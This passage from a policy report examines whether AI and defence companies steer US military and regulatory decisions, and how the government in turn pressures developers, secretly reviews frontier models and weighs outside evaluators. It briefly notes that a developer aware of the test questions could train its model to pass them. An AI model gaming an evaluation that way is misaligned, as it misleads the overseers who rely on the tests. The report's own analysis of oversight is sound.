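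The test does not quite fit the claim that the government steers developers, because a developer under pressure has not sought the change. The table therefore uses an adapted version of the test.

| | Companies steer the government | The government steers companies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The rule or purchase that would best serve the public | What the developer did and said before the pressure |
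| Change to look for | Policy moves towards what suppliers want | The developer changes its limits, research or public statements |
| Evidence of the cause | Drafts, lobbying records or overruled experts link a company's efforts to the change | A threat or promise came first, and business reasons do not explain the change |
| Evidence against | Officials had their own reasons, or the policy hurts suppliers | The developer refused, or had already changed |

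AI policy researchers have studied how companies seek influence more than whether they succeed. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics and 9 mentioned information management. The interviews show where experts expect to find capture, but cannot establish that it happened in a particular decision.

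### How far companies have steered the government

The industry has access to policymakers. Toh and Ayoub report in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 total. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, spent $1.7 million, about triple its 2020 total. The older defence contractors Lockheed Martin and RTX spent far more, $22.3 million between them. AI investors and companies have also created Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to slow down AI. Its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

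Some people from the industry have taken government roles. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became the Army's under secretary in 2025 and oversees how it buys equipment. He said he would stay out of most matters affecting Anduril and give up his remaining shares. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab joined the Army Reserve to help guide its AI strategy. The Army says they will have no role in its contracts, but an adviser can still help a company by persuading the Army that it needs the kind of product the company sells.

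The Pentagon also relies on suppliers to tell it whether their products work. Its Defense Innovation Unit asked AI contractors to fill in worksheets on how they followed the department's ethical principles. The unit's 2022 review found that contractors often left out even basic details of their algorithms, and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines from its website.

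None of this proves capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test applies to particular decisions. One candidate for that test is the weakening of the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, which makes contractors certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. The law originally applied to contracts above $100,000. By 2025 Congress had raised the threshold to $10 million, about nine times the original figure adjusted for inflation. Congress has also exempted commercial products and companies that do not usually sell to the military. The Pentagon has applied the commercial exemption to Palantir's Maven licences, although only Palantir can sell them.

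The public interest is fairly clear, since a buyer with one possible supplier needs some way to check the price. Policy has moved in the sellers' favour, and technology executives have campaigned for fewer purchasing rules. Frontier developers may benefit from the change, but they can hardly have caused most of it, because Congress widened the commercial exemption in the 1990s, long before they sold anything to the military. Older contractors such as Honeywell have used the exemption to raise prices.

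Cuts to weapons testing may be a more recent example of capture. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, propose judging such cuts against the strict risk thresholds that governments developed for nuclear and other dangerous systems. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced these thresholds with vaguer standards that make military AI easier to adopt. The paper is useful evidence of what the public interest requires and how thinking about risk has changed, but it does not establish why the Pentagon cut its testing.

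Pentagon leaders may already have wanted to move faster, in which case companies may have encouraged their decision without causing it. Emile Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". Gonzalez, in a 2024 paper for Brown University, describes a network of executives, investors, researchers, journalists and Pentagon leaders who promote similar ideas. A draft rule in a company's own words would be stronger evidence of company influence, as would records of officials overruling their testers after a company complained.

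Some of the government's biggest decisions, such as the "any lawful use" demand and Anthropic's exclusion, went against frontier developers. Anthropic's rivals gained from the exclusion, but nothing public shows that they asked for it. The evidence of industry influence is strongest for purchasing and testing rules, and it involves Palantir and Anduril more than the frontier developers.

A supplier can also gain influence without lobbying, because officials come to need its product. In the summer of 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products, but within a month it said they could disregard the instruction for now. The NSA was allowed to keep using Mythos, although Anthropic was in an open dispute with the head of the Pentagon. The lawsuits may have contributed to the Air Force's reversal, but the NSA officials who defended Mythos did so because they needed it.

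### How far the government has steered developers

Reason's *The Pentagon is eating Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that military spending is drawing technology companies away from consumers and back towards government contracts. This is doubtful as an account of frontier developers' income, at least for Anthropic, which expected only a small percentage of its revenue to come from the public sector. The government more plausibly gains influence by threatening the rest of a company's business.

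The clearest threat was against Anthropic, and it failed to change the company's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, which could have been a response to pressure or ordinary bargaining. Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons almost a year before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms, so commercial interests probably explain that decision better than pressure does.

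OpenAI is the hardest case to judge. It narrowed its public limits on weapons while working for a customer that wanted fewer of them, and it reached its classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Either fear of the same treatment or the chance to take a rival's business would explain this. A few days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's stronger wording on surveillance, so the company evidently had some room to bargain.

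It would be more worrying if the government changed what developers say in public, because people depend on developers for warnings about their own models. Researchers could compare what each company published about military AI before and after February 2026, using developers without government contracts as a control group. The comparison would still miss warnings that a company decided not to write.

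Some government leverage is proper. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation bases its argument on a line of Supreme Court cases under which the government may choose which activities to fund, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says or does outside the funded work. The Pentagon could therefore require a model on its own network to answer questions about missiles, but it could not make the contract depend on the developer's silence about autonomous weapons.

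### Buyer, tester and regulator at once

In 2026 the government also became more involved in testing frontier models before their release. In May, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests cover risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the group doing the testing includes the Pentagon and the NSA, and that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details.

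President Trump then ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing the most powerful models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to it at the White House on 4 August. Developers can choose to give the government a model up to 30 days before release, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Trump's order lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify, using a process that may be classified. During the review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model.

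The administration has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and Democrats were pressing the White House about it in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

The NSA's two roles could conflict. While it was using Mythos to protect the Pentagon's systems, officials were also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. If a review found that a new model was unusually good at such attacks, a tester concerned with public safety might want the developer to delay the release or restrict that ability. An intelligence agency would have reason to want the model soon, with the ability intact.

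The Pentagon nearly had a similar conflict. In May the administration considered having the Pentagon safety-test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The department had just spent months demanding models with fewer restrictions, and it would have judged whether those models were restricted enough.

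A developer may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review by one of its customers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. This suggests the companies connect safety measures with sales, but not that officials have threatened anyone's contract.

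There are good reasons to involve these agencies. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how attackers break into networks, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the government may need to classify the tests, but he told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". A columnist for Semafor suspects that the government has little to hide yet because its methods are so immature, in which case publishing the procedure would do it little harm.

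The secrecy may help large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, and customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. But open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so their developers can avoid a month's delay. The secrecy is the sort of barrier Stigler described, but Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that large developers sought it.

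In September the president and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to further commitments, which include independent audits and stronger internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that they are not legally binding. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

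The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), might be the natural body to do the checking, but it is small and its independence is in doubt. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the commerce secretary had also invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI. One is Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, which has a Pentagon contract to test language models. A White House official attributed the move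 to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more money and attention, but it could also make it harder for the agency to publish findings that embarrass the administration or a favoured supplier.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI. Her bipartisan FRONTIER Act would separate that oversight from the agencies that use the models for war and intelligence. Officials who do not need a model for their own missions would have less reason to approve it. The Act would not remove every conflict of interest, because a civilian agency can also buy AI or promote American exports.

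### Reporting rules before Congress

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to use the Pentagon's buying power to learn more about its suppliers (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A company with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the Pentagon about its security measures, who can access its models' weights, and any "concerning" behaviour by the models. It would have to report a serious incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours and a major vulnerability within seven days, and certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate.

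Which developers the bill covers depends on whether "worth" means an agreement's ceiling or the money committed under it. If it means the ceiling, the bill would have covered from the start all four developers that signed agreements in July 2025, but if it means the money committed at signing, those agreements alone would not have brought any of them under the bill.

The bill would help the Pentagon hold suppliers to a security standard, which would also benefit the developers' other customers. But the information Vincent lists is about the companies and would go to the Pentagon. The public would not learn how the military uses the models, and developers would not learn whether the military had broken their usage policies.

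The bill could also give the government more influence over whom developers hire. Banks has stressed the risk from Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A company that must report who can access its weights may hesitate to hire foreign researchers, even if no rule forbids it.

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), it contains similar deadlines for contractors but would also bar most autonomous lethal weapons and require strict testing of high-risk military AI. The October bill, as Vincent describes it, keeps the duties for companies but omits the limits on the military. Senators from both parties may find it easier to agree on inspecting suppliers than on restricting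 the armed forces.

The annual defence authorisation act is a more promising route, because Congress passes one almost every year. The act for 2026 directed the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, according to Legis1. For 2027, an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the Pentagon to write voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors. Guidance can help companies that want to improve, but it gives officials little power to make the others do so.

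Another House proposal for 2027 would cover the military itself. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, and to protect people who disclose them. An analyst who found that a model kept confusing civilian and military vehicles could report it without going to the press. The proposal was vague on most details, including who outside the Pentagon would see the reports.

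### Competition, portability and public expertise

In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. The bill would make the Pentagon award major AI and cloud contracts competitively, keep control of government data and favour systems that work with more than one supplier. It would also restrict companies' use of military data to train commercial products without permission.

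These rules address dependence on one supplier, as the Army developed with Maven. They cannot create more frontier developers, because the main obstacle is the cost of training a model. CSET's *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, which examined how breaking up large technology companies might affect the Pentagon, points out that those companies control much of the data, computing power and talent behind AI. A competition policy that weakened them could leave the military with more suppliers but worse products. The Warren and Schmitt bill avoids most of that risk because it regulates purchases and does not break companies up.

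Competition between developers can reduce lock-in, but it also weakens each developer's power to insist on limits on how the government uses its models. If Congress wanted to prevent both lock-in and unrestricted surveillance, it would have to combine a law promoting competition with rules on use.

The White House's M-25-22 memo already recommends portability terms to civilian agencies, so that they can take their data and models elsewhere. The Pentagon has tried a more ambitious version called Open DAGIR, in which outside companies bring their tools into a government-owned data environment, according to Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes*.

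Owning the data is only part of the solution because a military platform also needs an ontology, a shared description of what the data refers to and how things are related. For example, the ontology may record that a radar track, a photograph and a line in an intelligence report all describe the same ship. If the supplier owns the software that makes these connections, the government can copy every record but will still have to reconstruct the connections. A useful contract would therefore cover the ontology and require the supplier to demonstrate a transfer before the contract ends.

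The Army has been moving towards greater concentration. It combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion. This could simplify purchasing and lower prices, but it gives one company a larger role in how the Army organises its data.

Toh and Mullins think the deeper problem is that the government has given up too much of its own expertise. They contrast the Second World War, when officials set the terms on which industry produced weapons, with the period since the late 1970s, when the government increasingly left development to companies. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI, especially its data systems. They would still let it buy commercial technology, and they accept that rebuilding this capacity would be slower and more expensive at first.

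Hiring technical experts would reduce the government's dependence more than a reporting rule would, because officials could check a supplier's statements and sometimes do the work themselves. They could also better judge which restrictions they need from a supplier. But the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff. At $250,000 a year each, 40 experts would use up CAISI's entire budget, leaving nothing for computers.

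Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* proposes a reserve of AI specialists, a dedicated military career track and better pay. A reserve could bring in experts quickly, but many would presumably come from the companies whose products they might assess. The career track would take longer but create fewer conflicts of interest. Toh and Ayoub also want Congress to have its own technical experts, since lawmakers now depend heavily on people with a stake in regulation.

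The AI Now Institute's *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, recommends keeping military AI systems separate from commercial ones, because people's personal data can end up in commercial models and then help the military with surveillance and targeting. Separation would also stop military requirements from influencing the public's models. But few governments could afford to train a frontier model of their own, so a fully separate military system would probably be less capable. Toh and Ayoub suggest that a commission first study whether the military and the public should share models.

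### Outside evaluators and classified networks

Outside evaluators can test a company's safety statements without relying on the company or its government customer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let such evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

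This access would not let the evaluators see how the military uses Claude on classified networks, because Anthropic's own employees cannot see that. An evaluator could in theory join OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon. They would need a clearance and the department's permission, and could not publish classified findings.

They could still test a government version before the developer delivers it, if the agreement covers that version. They might ask the public and military versions of a model the same thousand questions about tracking people, and compare how often each refuses. The comparison would help clarify what phrases such as "minimal refusal rates" mean in practice. It would not show whether an analyst later used the model to track foreign spies or American protesters.

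Only someone with access to the network can find that out. Congress's auditors at GAO and the Pentagon's weapons-testing office could do some of this work, though the department has cut that office's staff and spending. Toh and Ayoub want to expand the office, protect its independence and keep its annual unclassified reports. Such reports could include failure rates and the number of serious incidents without revealing targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making standard AI tests a formal part of the Pentagon's evaluations.
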